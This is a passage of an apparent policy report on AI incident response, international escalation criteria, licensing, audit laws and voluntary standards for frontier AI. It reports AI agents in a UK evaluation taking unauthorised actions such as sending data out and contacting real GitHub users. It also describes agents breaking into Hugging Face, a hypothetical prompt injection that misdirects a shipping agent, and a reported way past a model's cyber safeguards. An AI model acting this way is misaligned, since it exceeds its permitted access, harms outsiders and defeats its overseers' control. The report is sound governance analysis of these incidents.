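The ten UK test runs in which AI agents took unauthorised actions came to light in this way. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

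On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the saved records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions from the previous few days. The alarm had led them to only one of the runs where these actions occurred.

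| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The first row does not show a failure rate of 21%, because the runs were not independent. One agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the actions, and later agents used things it had left online. The institute also says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

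The maintainer who refused the malicious code and a member of the public who safely examined suspicious code could each have reported a hostile stranger, but neither could have known that the stranger was an AI agent in a government test.

Before publishing its account, UK AISI notified GitHub, the platform on which the agents had acted. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties and arranged to work with METR on an independent review. It published on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, a week after the discovery. It didn't say when it notified GitHub, so outsiders can't tell how soon after the discovery it did so.

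The institute probably had no duty under any AI incident law to publish. Those laws bind developers, and it found no resulting harm.

It openly reports its own mistakes. The alarm came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a way to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also broke the rules in runs without that fault. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

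UK AISI has since tightened internet access and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This time the attacks took place in simulations, so no outsiders were at risk.

### Japan's framework for organisations

The Japanese institute has concentrated on what organisations should do when their own AI systems fail. Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out an "AI Incident Response System", which is a set of concepts rather than software or an office. It extends NIST's guide to handling cyberattacks. Japan AISI argues that this guide assumes a system's parts stay fairly fixed, whereas an AI system may use different data and outside services each time it runs.

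The approach book defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate. The definition applies regardless of who instructed the system, so it can include cases that the US agencies would class as cyberattacks.

Senior executives, such as a chief AI officer, use the framework to set policy. Security teams and system administrators turn it into procedures, and policymakers can use it to develop common rules. In a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs.

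Two criteria run through the framework. Observability is how far staff can follow a system's decisions, internal state and data as it runs, which they need in order to detect and analyse a failure. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage, for example by disconnecting one outside service and leaving the rest running. Together they give four situations, applied here to the hospital assistant that wrote wrong doses:

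| Situation | Can staff see what went wrong? | Can they contain it? | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Staff find that an update cut off the doctors' notes, and restore the earlier version |
| Limited control | Yes | No | Staff find the cause but have to wait for the software company to act |
| Limited observation | No | Yes | Staff switch the whole assistant off because they don't know which part is faulty |
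| Unmanaged | No | No | Wrong letters continue and nobody can explain them |

The hospital group in that example was in the third situation when it switched off the assistant on 12 March.

Japan AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a hidden instruction in a report causes a company's planning agent to ship goods in the middle of the night. The developer says the model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the company never learns the cause. With better records and finer controls, the company could have blocked that one shipment and kept everything else running. The case illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that the framework works in practice.

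The plan to have AI diagnose and contain incidents is the most debatable part. In one scenario, AI completes the response before any person intervenes. That would be fast, but if the diagnosis were wrong, the automatic repair might alter evidence a human investigator needed.

An organisation that followed the framework would have better facts to report, but it would still need a body to report them to. The EU's AI Office receives mandatory reports and can fine providers, but the UK and Japanese institutes have no comparable powers.

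### A network for evaluation

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government said at the time that the UK would coordinate the network.

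The network's new name fits its work. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members discussed how to test AI agents and completed their first joint guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping suitable logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is for outside evaluators whose work businesses and governments are expected to rely on.

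There is no public sign that members share incidents through the network. When UK AISI described its response to the July test runs, it named GitHub, the two developers and METR, but not the other institutes. Those institutes may have been told privately. Any that ran similar tests with open internet access would have had good reason to want the information on 28 July, a week before it became public.

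The network could add incident sharing with few new arrangements, since its members already know one another and its guidance on logs would make their records easier to compare. But it has no member from China, which also trains advanced models, or from most of the countries where people use these models.

The OECD reaches more countries, and its definitions and reporting form give them common terms. But its monitor relies on published news, so it cannot warn a government about an incident that is still confidential.

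### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to the nuclear hotline. The article quotes the White House, which announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September, and China's State Council, which announced one for "AI incidents" the next day. The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

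The alert channel between the US and China was not yet open when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it in a speech that the news agency Report covered on 11 November. He said it would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the governments plan to share good practice on testing.

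Neither announcement, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a threshold. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese bank and does no damage. Washington might consider this too minor to mention, but if Beijing discovered the intrusion itself, it might take it for espionage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Officials who had already discussed minor cases would find it easier to believe an innocent explanation of a serious one.

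A government can only pass on information it has. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, their commentary on the channel, Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would need. The US has no general federal reporting duty, and the voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators.

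China has nearly the opposite problem. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin find no Chinese equivalent of the US centre. Responsibility is divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, and others, so an urgent message from Washington could reach an office where nobody can assess it.

### When should an incident go abroad?

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a threshold that any such channel could use. They drew on the EU and Californian laws and on practice in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and arranged eight criteria as a sequence of questions that leads to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means others should receive information or support, and "discard" means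 no international action is needed.

| Criterion | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Did an AI system help cause the event? | Discard if it clearly did not; if in doubt, continue and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Is the field, such as defence, excluded? | Continue; the proposal excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Has the developer lost the confirmed ability to correct a system or shut it down? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
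| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with another in the past 30, 60 or 90 days? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Is there harm in one of MIT's ten categories, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's severity scale? | Escalate if both are true |
| 6. Spread | Is there confirmed harm in two countries? If not, is harm spreading across borders? | Escalate if two countries are harmed, or if spreading harm is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it; otherwise alert if it is crossing borders |
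| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate if yes |
| 8. Near miss | Would a narrowly averted event have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Alert if both are true; otherwise discard |

The immediate triggers follow a public health precedent, under which governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild. Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for confirmed harm makes little sense when a model is stolen. The developer can know that the weights were stolen without knowing what the thief does with them. Under California's law, the theft becomes reportable only when someone is killed or injured.

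The time limits in the fourth criterion depend on the kind of root cause. Assessors look back 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of use, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The last two searches need information from several developers, so Gomez and colleagues expect only a central body could do them.

For the seventh criterion, assessors estimate how much of the change caused by an incident cannot be undone. They call this fraction D, which runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). They estimate it separately for four questions:

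- Can anyone stop the harmful process?
- Can the operator regain control?
- Can engineers restore the system and its data?
- Can society recover, for instance by regaining trust in an institution?

If an incident destroys 1,000 records and engineers can recover 800, D for the data is 0.2. On the first day, before anyone has checked the backups, assessors use the worst figure consistent with the evidence, which may be 1, and revise it later. If the operator can never regain control, D is 1 for both the data and society.

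### A water supply, criterion by criterion

A hypothetical incident illustrates these questions. A Portuguese company sells an AI tool that sets the dose of disinfectant in drinking water. On 3 May, an update makes the tool set the dose too low at one plant in Portugal, and 60 people fall ill and recover. The plant switches the tool off on 5 May, but utilities in Spain and Morocco are running the same version.

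1. The plant's logs show that the tool chose the wrong dose, so AI was a cause.
2. No exclusion applies.
3. None of the immediate triggers applies, because the company can still correct the tool.
4. Nobody knows of a similar event in the past 30 days, so assessors consider this one alone.
5. The harm is physical, but injuries without deaths reach only level 2 on MIT's scale.
6. Only Portugal has confirmed harm. Assessors would probably treat it as still spreading, though, because the faulty version is in use abroad.

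The outcome then depends on who can remove the update. If the company can withdraw it remotely from Portugal, nobody abroad has to act, and since the patients recover, the result is an alert. If engineers in Spain and Morocco have to remove it themselves, the result is escalation. Even one mild confirmed illness in Spain would also mean escalation.

Timing can change the answer too. Suppose the company withdraws the update, but one Spanish plant misses the notice and people there fall ill 40 days after the Portuguese patients. Because the limit is 30 days, assessors would treat the Spanish illnesses as a new event in one country, even though the same software caused both.

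Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution should make the assessment or whom it should contact. In this case, the network of institutes could reach Spain, because the EU is a member, but not Morocco. Health and water authorities would probably be quicker in both countries.

The proposal has a weakness in how it ranks events. Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation regardless of severity, so one mild illness in each would qualify. But MIT's level 3 extends to 99 deaths, so an accident that killed 90 people in one country, with no sign of spreading and no consequences elsewhere, could be discarded. Discarding it is defensible if the only question is whether other countries need to act, but it would be hard to explain to a government whose citizens use the same product and might want to know. A lower threshold for alerts would address most of that concern.

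Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented events. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for distinct, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as an espionage campaign by state-backed hackers who used an AI coding tool. They worked badly for psychological harm and sexual deepfakes, neither of which reached level 4 in any category. Both were escalated only because the harm had crossed borders.

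Gomez and colleagues discarded a case about military targeting because it was military, although their proposal's own rules exclude no field.

Some harms are also continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis. Because people use ChatGPT worldwide, the sixth criterion would always be met, so an alarm based on it would sound constantly and be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set level. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure, because their published figures use different definitions.

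### Institutes as recipients of reports

The case for sending incident reports to the institutes is that their staff, like those at the US centre, could try to reproduce a reported failure to check the developer's explanation. A police force or an emergency office would usually have to take that explanation on trust.

The institutes' focus on advanced models limits which incident reports they can handle well. They would be well suited to reports of an agent leaving its test environment, but reports of a wrong dose in a hospital letter belong with a health regulator, which knows the medicine and can order the hospital to act. The regulator might still ask an institute for technical help.

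Keeping companies' cooperation is a greater difficulty. UK AISI can switch off a developer's filters only because the developer allows it, and an institute that embarrassed its partners might lose that access. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since UK AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in August and was still publishing unflattering results about a new OpenAI model eight weeks later. But it had found both sets of behaviour in its own tests, and companies might react differently if it published failures they had reported in confidence.

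Institutes also have good reasons to keep some things secret. In a post for the network, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as details of how to defeat safeguards. An institute could do the same with incidents by publishing what happened and which versions were affected, but leaving out anything that would help someone repeat the incident.

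The UK case also raises a conflict of interest, because the institute ran the agents that misbehaved, investigated the incident and published the report. It handled this better than some companies did, and METR's review would provide an outside check. If institutes are to receive incident reports from others, they should routinely report their own incidents to another body.

Institutes vary widely in capacity, and the best-funded are not in the countries that develop the most models. Lee and Hedlin put the US centre's annual budget at $15 million and the UK institute's at almost $90 million. They also cite a count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers.

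Many countries have no AI safety institute. Under international health rules, 196 states report every year on their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, because a country that sends a warning abroad currently cannot find out in advance whether anyone in the receiving country can act on it.

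## Why are standards kept apart from licensing and mandatory approval?

CAISI, ISO, the Frontier Model Forum and the national institutes can advise AI companies, but none can forbid a company to release a model. A licensing authority could, because the licensed activity is illegal without its permission. Mandatory approval goes further, since an authority must examine and clear each product before release. Most standards writers want neither power, for practical reasons. Some politicians and campaigners came to believe that somebody should have one of these powers after seeing agents break out of their tests in 2026.

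### Six steps from advice to permission

Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model on Monday and wants to release it on Friday. The table lists six kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest, and shows how each would affect that plan. Neither the US nor the EU has a general licence for AI developers or a general approval procedure for their models, so the last two examples come from nuclear power and medicine.

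| Kind of rule | Real example | Who decides | Release on Friday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | The October 2026 US practices for agents that escape control | The developer | Yes |
| Duty to report | California's SB 53 | The developer judges whether an event qualifies; the state can seek a penalty for silence | Yes; the duty to report starts only after an incident |
| Audit | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | An independent auditor reports on the company's compliance | Yes; the audit is annual |
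| Certification | EU AI Act, for some biometric systems | An outside body that the provider hires and a national authority has designated | Not without a certificate |
| Licence to operate | US nuclear reactors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Only if the company already holds a licence |
| Approval of each product | US medicines | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not until the FDA has approved this product |

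Compulsory certification, licensing and product approval require a developer to get consent before starting. Voluntary standards, reporting duties and audits do not, and an authority or a court deals with any problem later.

Certification can fall on either side of that line, because it is often voluntary but sometimes required. A company can sell AI without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the EU AI Act requires an outside body to certify some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. A provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards can assess its own system instead. These rules will affect providers from December 2027, when the postponed duties on high-risk systems apply.

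A licence covers an operator or a plant, while an approval covers one product. A US reactor's first licence can last 40 years, but a drug company needs a new approval for each new drug. The difference would be large for AI developers, who release several models a year and update them in between. In the earlier hospital example, a licensed software company could have installed version 5.2 of its letter assistant without asking anyone, but under product approval it might have had to wait.

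### Why standards bodies avoid the power to refuse

A voluntary document is quick to change because changing it doesn't affect anyone's legal rights. The October practices appeared about three months after the Hugging Face break-in. An authority that rewrote its licence conditions that quickly would still have to consult companies, give them notice and defend the changes in court.

The argument is much weaker for formal standards. In GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), NIST's Jesse Dunietz admits that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older, predictive systems when agents arrived. Lawmakers can even be faster than standards bodies. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, and the change became law about eight months later, while the first European standard for those rules took 38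 months.

Voluntary standards also need no new authority. NIST can publish guidance under its existing powers, whereas a licensing system needs a statute, staff who can judge applications and a procedure for appeals. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the legal scholar Neel Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government has the expertise or the agreed measurements that licensing would need.

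Incident reporting depends most on candour, and a company is likely to tell more to an office that cannot close it down. In aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports while the FAA keeps the power to punish. But nuclear power suggests that companies can be candid under a licensing regime. Reactor operators must report certain events to the commission that licenses them, and they also undergo frank, confidential reviews by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The most candid accounts seem to need a recipient other than the licensor, and an AI licensing law could provide for one.

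Finally, a licence can shut out small firms. A large developer can pay for months of tests and legal work before it earns anything from a model, but a start-up may not be able to. In an open letter published by Mozilla in October 2023, researchers and executives, including Meta's Yann LeCun, warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Large companies have made related objections. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Meta could easily afford a licence, so protecting small firms is probably not its main concern.

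### The case for a licence

The best-known request for an AI licensing system came from OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself. In May 2023 its head, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing the scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release, and IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

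Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), gave a fuller argument. It rests on three features of the most capable models:

- dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly;
- developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a model after release;
- a model's abilities can spread quickly to other people, for example through theft.

If all three hold, a regulator that waits for an incident may act too late, because nobody can recall a stolen or copied model. Under a reporting duty, the regulator would learn of the harm only after it had begun.

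Anderljung and colleagues considered a deployment licence, which would let a developer release a model widely only after showing that it met a set of safety standards. They added that a development licence might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before release. Both licences would still need standards, because the licensing authority must have something to judge applications against.

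They did not recommend licensing the systems of 2023 because they thought it might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Licensing might become justified once models could threaten public safety above a high threshold of severity. The main dispute is whether models have now crossed that threshold. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have caused neither widespread deaths nor more than a billion dollars of damage. But the threshold concerns what models could do, so the absence of such harm so far doesn't settle the dispute.

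The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for a development licence more than the case for product approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release that an authority could have refused. The UK institute's agents also misbehaved in a test. A rule requiring more tests before release, without rules for containing them, could have given agents more chances to escape. A development licence could have required working barriers and live monitoring before the agents started.

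*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to that idea. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies six months to sort AI into hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The levels are modelled on the US system for classifying nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. This arrangement is closer to permanent inspection than to a licence, and it would cover the period in which the summer's failures occurred.

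### What Congress was offered

Lawmakers had been moving towards licensing before the summer. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences from an independent oversight body. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would move more slowly, starting with testing. The most powerful developers would have to submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would then use the results to prepare a plan for Congress, which would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a sympathetic account from a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat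 to human survival, notes that the department would have 360 days and that the options for handling superintelligence include nationalisation.

Proposals for AI legislation multiplied after the Hugging Face break-in. House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Senate leaders from both parties were negotiating a bill (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Rep. Pramila Jayapal released a framework on 1 October (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026), and by mid-October Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft. In November, three representatives published an outline for AI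 safety legislation (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | What happens before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Compulsory government testing | A developer could not release a model without submitting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No consent; the developer must be able to slow or shut down its model | The Department of Homeland Security, if a system could cause catastrophic harm |
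| Senate negotiations | A duty to design products to prevent catastrophe | The government, with a right of challenge in federal court |
| Jayapal's National AI Charter Act | A charter for the company, and federal approval of high-risk systems | The authorities that grant charters and approvals |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests and outside evaluation, but no consent | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
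| SAFE AI Act outline | Safety frameworks and outside checks; the announcement mentions no licence | The government, in serious and immediate danger |

Only Jayapal's plan is a full licensing system. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth a billion dollars or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. Each charter would need renewal every ten years. The objection about small firms applies strongly to this plan, since even a start-up would need a charter, and the framework does not yet define "AI company". The proposal also goes well beyond safety. It would put union representatives on company boards and ban owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.

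Most of the other proposals from 2026 would let developers proceed unless the government intervened, which changes who has to produce evidence. Suppose evaluators disagree about whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous germ, and no test can settle the matter within a month. Under product approval, the developer could not release the model until it had shown that the model is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release it during the dispute, because the government would have to show a judge that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk.

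Anthropic's draft also sets a high threshold. The risk must be of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it must arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses nearly the same figures. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics doubt anyone would ever use such a power, and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Judging by public accounts, the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far below the threshold.

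The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, so some of the proposals may return in stronger form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a revised FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It also mentions a business leaders' group that wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on which ideas could become law, and Trump would probably oppose most of them. He said in September that existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

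### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Critics say a licensing authority would have nothing reliable to test against. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and its possible harms are hard to know in advance. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated use, while customers use one language model for thousands of purposes. The Risk Evaluation Act addresses this by putting tests first and leaving licensing decisions for later. An authority could also begin with conditions that are easier to check than a model's abilities, such as whether test machines can reach the internet and whether the shutdown mechanism works.

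The charge that licences protect established companies is harder to dismiss when those companies ask for licensing. Altman anticipated the charge in 2023 and said that the rules should not slow smaller start-ups. A size threshold can largely prevent that. Anthropic's framework, for instance, covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a small company may eventually build a dangerous model cheaply, and the authority would then have to lower the threshold, which would burden small companies again.

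Delay is another concern, especially for people who see AI as a race with China. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", two years after he had asked for licences. His emphasis had clearly changed, though the two positions are not strictly contradictory, since one licence could cover many products. Regulators can reduce the delay. The FDA, which reviews many AI tools that help doctors read scans, lets manufacturers have a plan for future changes approved along with the device, so they can make those changes without a new application each time.

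The last objection is that a government could use licences to reward friends or punish critics. That is a serious risk, but the events of June 2026 showed that it exists even without a licensing law.

### A model stopped without a licensing law

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow, said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and switched off both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls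 against a particular frontier model. Customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart say both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such interventions "presidential regulation" and find them less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Under a licensing statute, the criteria would at least be public and the company could appeal. On this view, the choice is between a formal power to stop models and an informal one.

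The episode weakens the claim that companies can speak freely to CAISI. CAISI cannot withdraw a permission, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export control order. A developer that discovers its safeguards can be bypassed now has to consider whether warning CAISI in confidence could lead to a suspension by another office. A written rule against using incident reports for export decisions would help, though it would have to allow for real emergencies.

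Voluntary review can come under similar pressure. In the first week of June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* found that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. A company can legally decline a review, but it may not feel free to after seeing Anthropic's models go offline for more than two weeks.

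### How voluntary standards acquire force

Europe has the most developed way of giving legal effect to voluntary standards. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it did in October for EN 18286 on quality management, providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law.

Once the high-risk rules apply, one company selling recruitment software might follow EN 18286 while another designs its own procedures. An inspector who doubts the first company's quality management has to find evidence against the presumption that it complies, whereas the second company has to prove that its procedures are good enough. Both approaches are legal, but a cautious lawyer will recommend the standard. The incentive is stronger for biometric systems, because a provider that applies the standards in full can avoid an outside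 assessment.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a dispute over building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private bodies write it and companies need not follow it. In 2024 it ruled that the public had a right to see several harmonised standards on toys, because people should be able to know the law. These judgments make it harder to describe a harmonised standard as only advice.

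Government purchasing can have a similar effect. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replies that the blueprint's gate, audits and severe-risk tests all rely on methods that do not yet exist. If officials introduced the gate before those methods existed, they would probably have to accept whatever tests the large suppliers already ran.

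Companies can require each other to follow standards through private contracts, without any official decision. After the October practices appeared, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to review the clauses on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity in their agreements with model developers. A hospital could require its supplier to follow the practices and pay for losses if it didn't. Insurers can also tie premiums to compliance. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, for example, charges a plant more if its operator does poorly in a confidential review. An AI insurer would first need to know which practices reduce claims, and current incident data are too thin to show that.

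Standards also matter in court. To win a negligence case, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Suppose a developer's agent escapes a test, the developer restarts it without checking that the shutdown mechanism works, and the agent then damages a software company's network. The software company's lawyers could cite the October practices, which advise verifying shutdown mechanisms before a restart, as evidence of what a careful developer does. An article in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become the benchmark for reasonable design and deployment, although the agencies state that the document is not legal guidance.

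A court need not treat the benchmark as decisive, whether or not a developer met it. In a 1932 American case, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found these tugs' owners liable because the precaution was plainly sensible. A developer that followed every published practice could therefore lose a case if it ignored an obvious danger. If Congress adopted the "duty of care" that senators discussed in September, courts would also have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and they would probably look to standards.

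### Audit laws

An audit law requires an outside check of a company but lets the company operate in the meantime. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. In California, an early version of SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report an auditor's misconduct. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks, the core of SB 813's approach.

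Under these schemes, a developer can release a model without permission, but an auditor needs some form of license to audit it. Licensing auditors is easier to defend than licensing developers, because a state can judge an auditor's independence and qualifications without knowing how to measure a model's danger.

Paying evaluators without compromising their independence remains difficult. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay their evaluators if the fee does not depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Company accountants work on similar terms. But evaluators may still feel pressure to please a developer that could hire them again. The Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors instead, which would solve this problem but require the government to compete with AI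 companies for staff.

An audit can be only as strict as the text the auditor applies. If the law lets a company write its own safety framework and the auditor checks only whether the company followed it, a company with a vague framework can pass easily. A common standard would let readers compare companies' results. Readers could then also use incident reports to check the auditors, by seeing whether the companies that passed had fewer serious failures.

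### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, includes audits without an audit law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways.
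2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The arrangement resembles the internal controls, audits and board committees that listed companies use to oversee their accounts, but financial auditors work under laws and common accounting rules. The Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, and it creates no penalty for a company that does nothing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards that their own auditors apply.

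Supporters see this order as sensible. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a path towards self-regulation but notes that important questions remain open. The signatories allow that it may later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). Lawmakers could learn from voluntary audits which checks find real faults.

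That would work only if outsiders could see the results, but under the Accord the auditors report to the company's own board. If an auditor discovered that agents could leave a test environment, the company might repair the fault without any other developer hearing of it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The Accord might still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that advertised audits it had not carried out would risk enforcement.

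### Where the distinction holds

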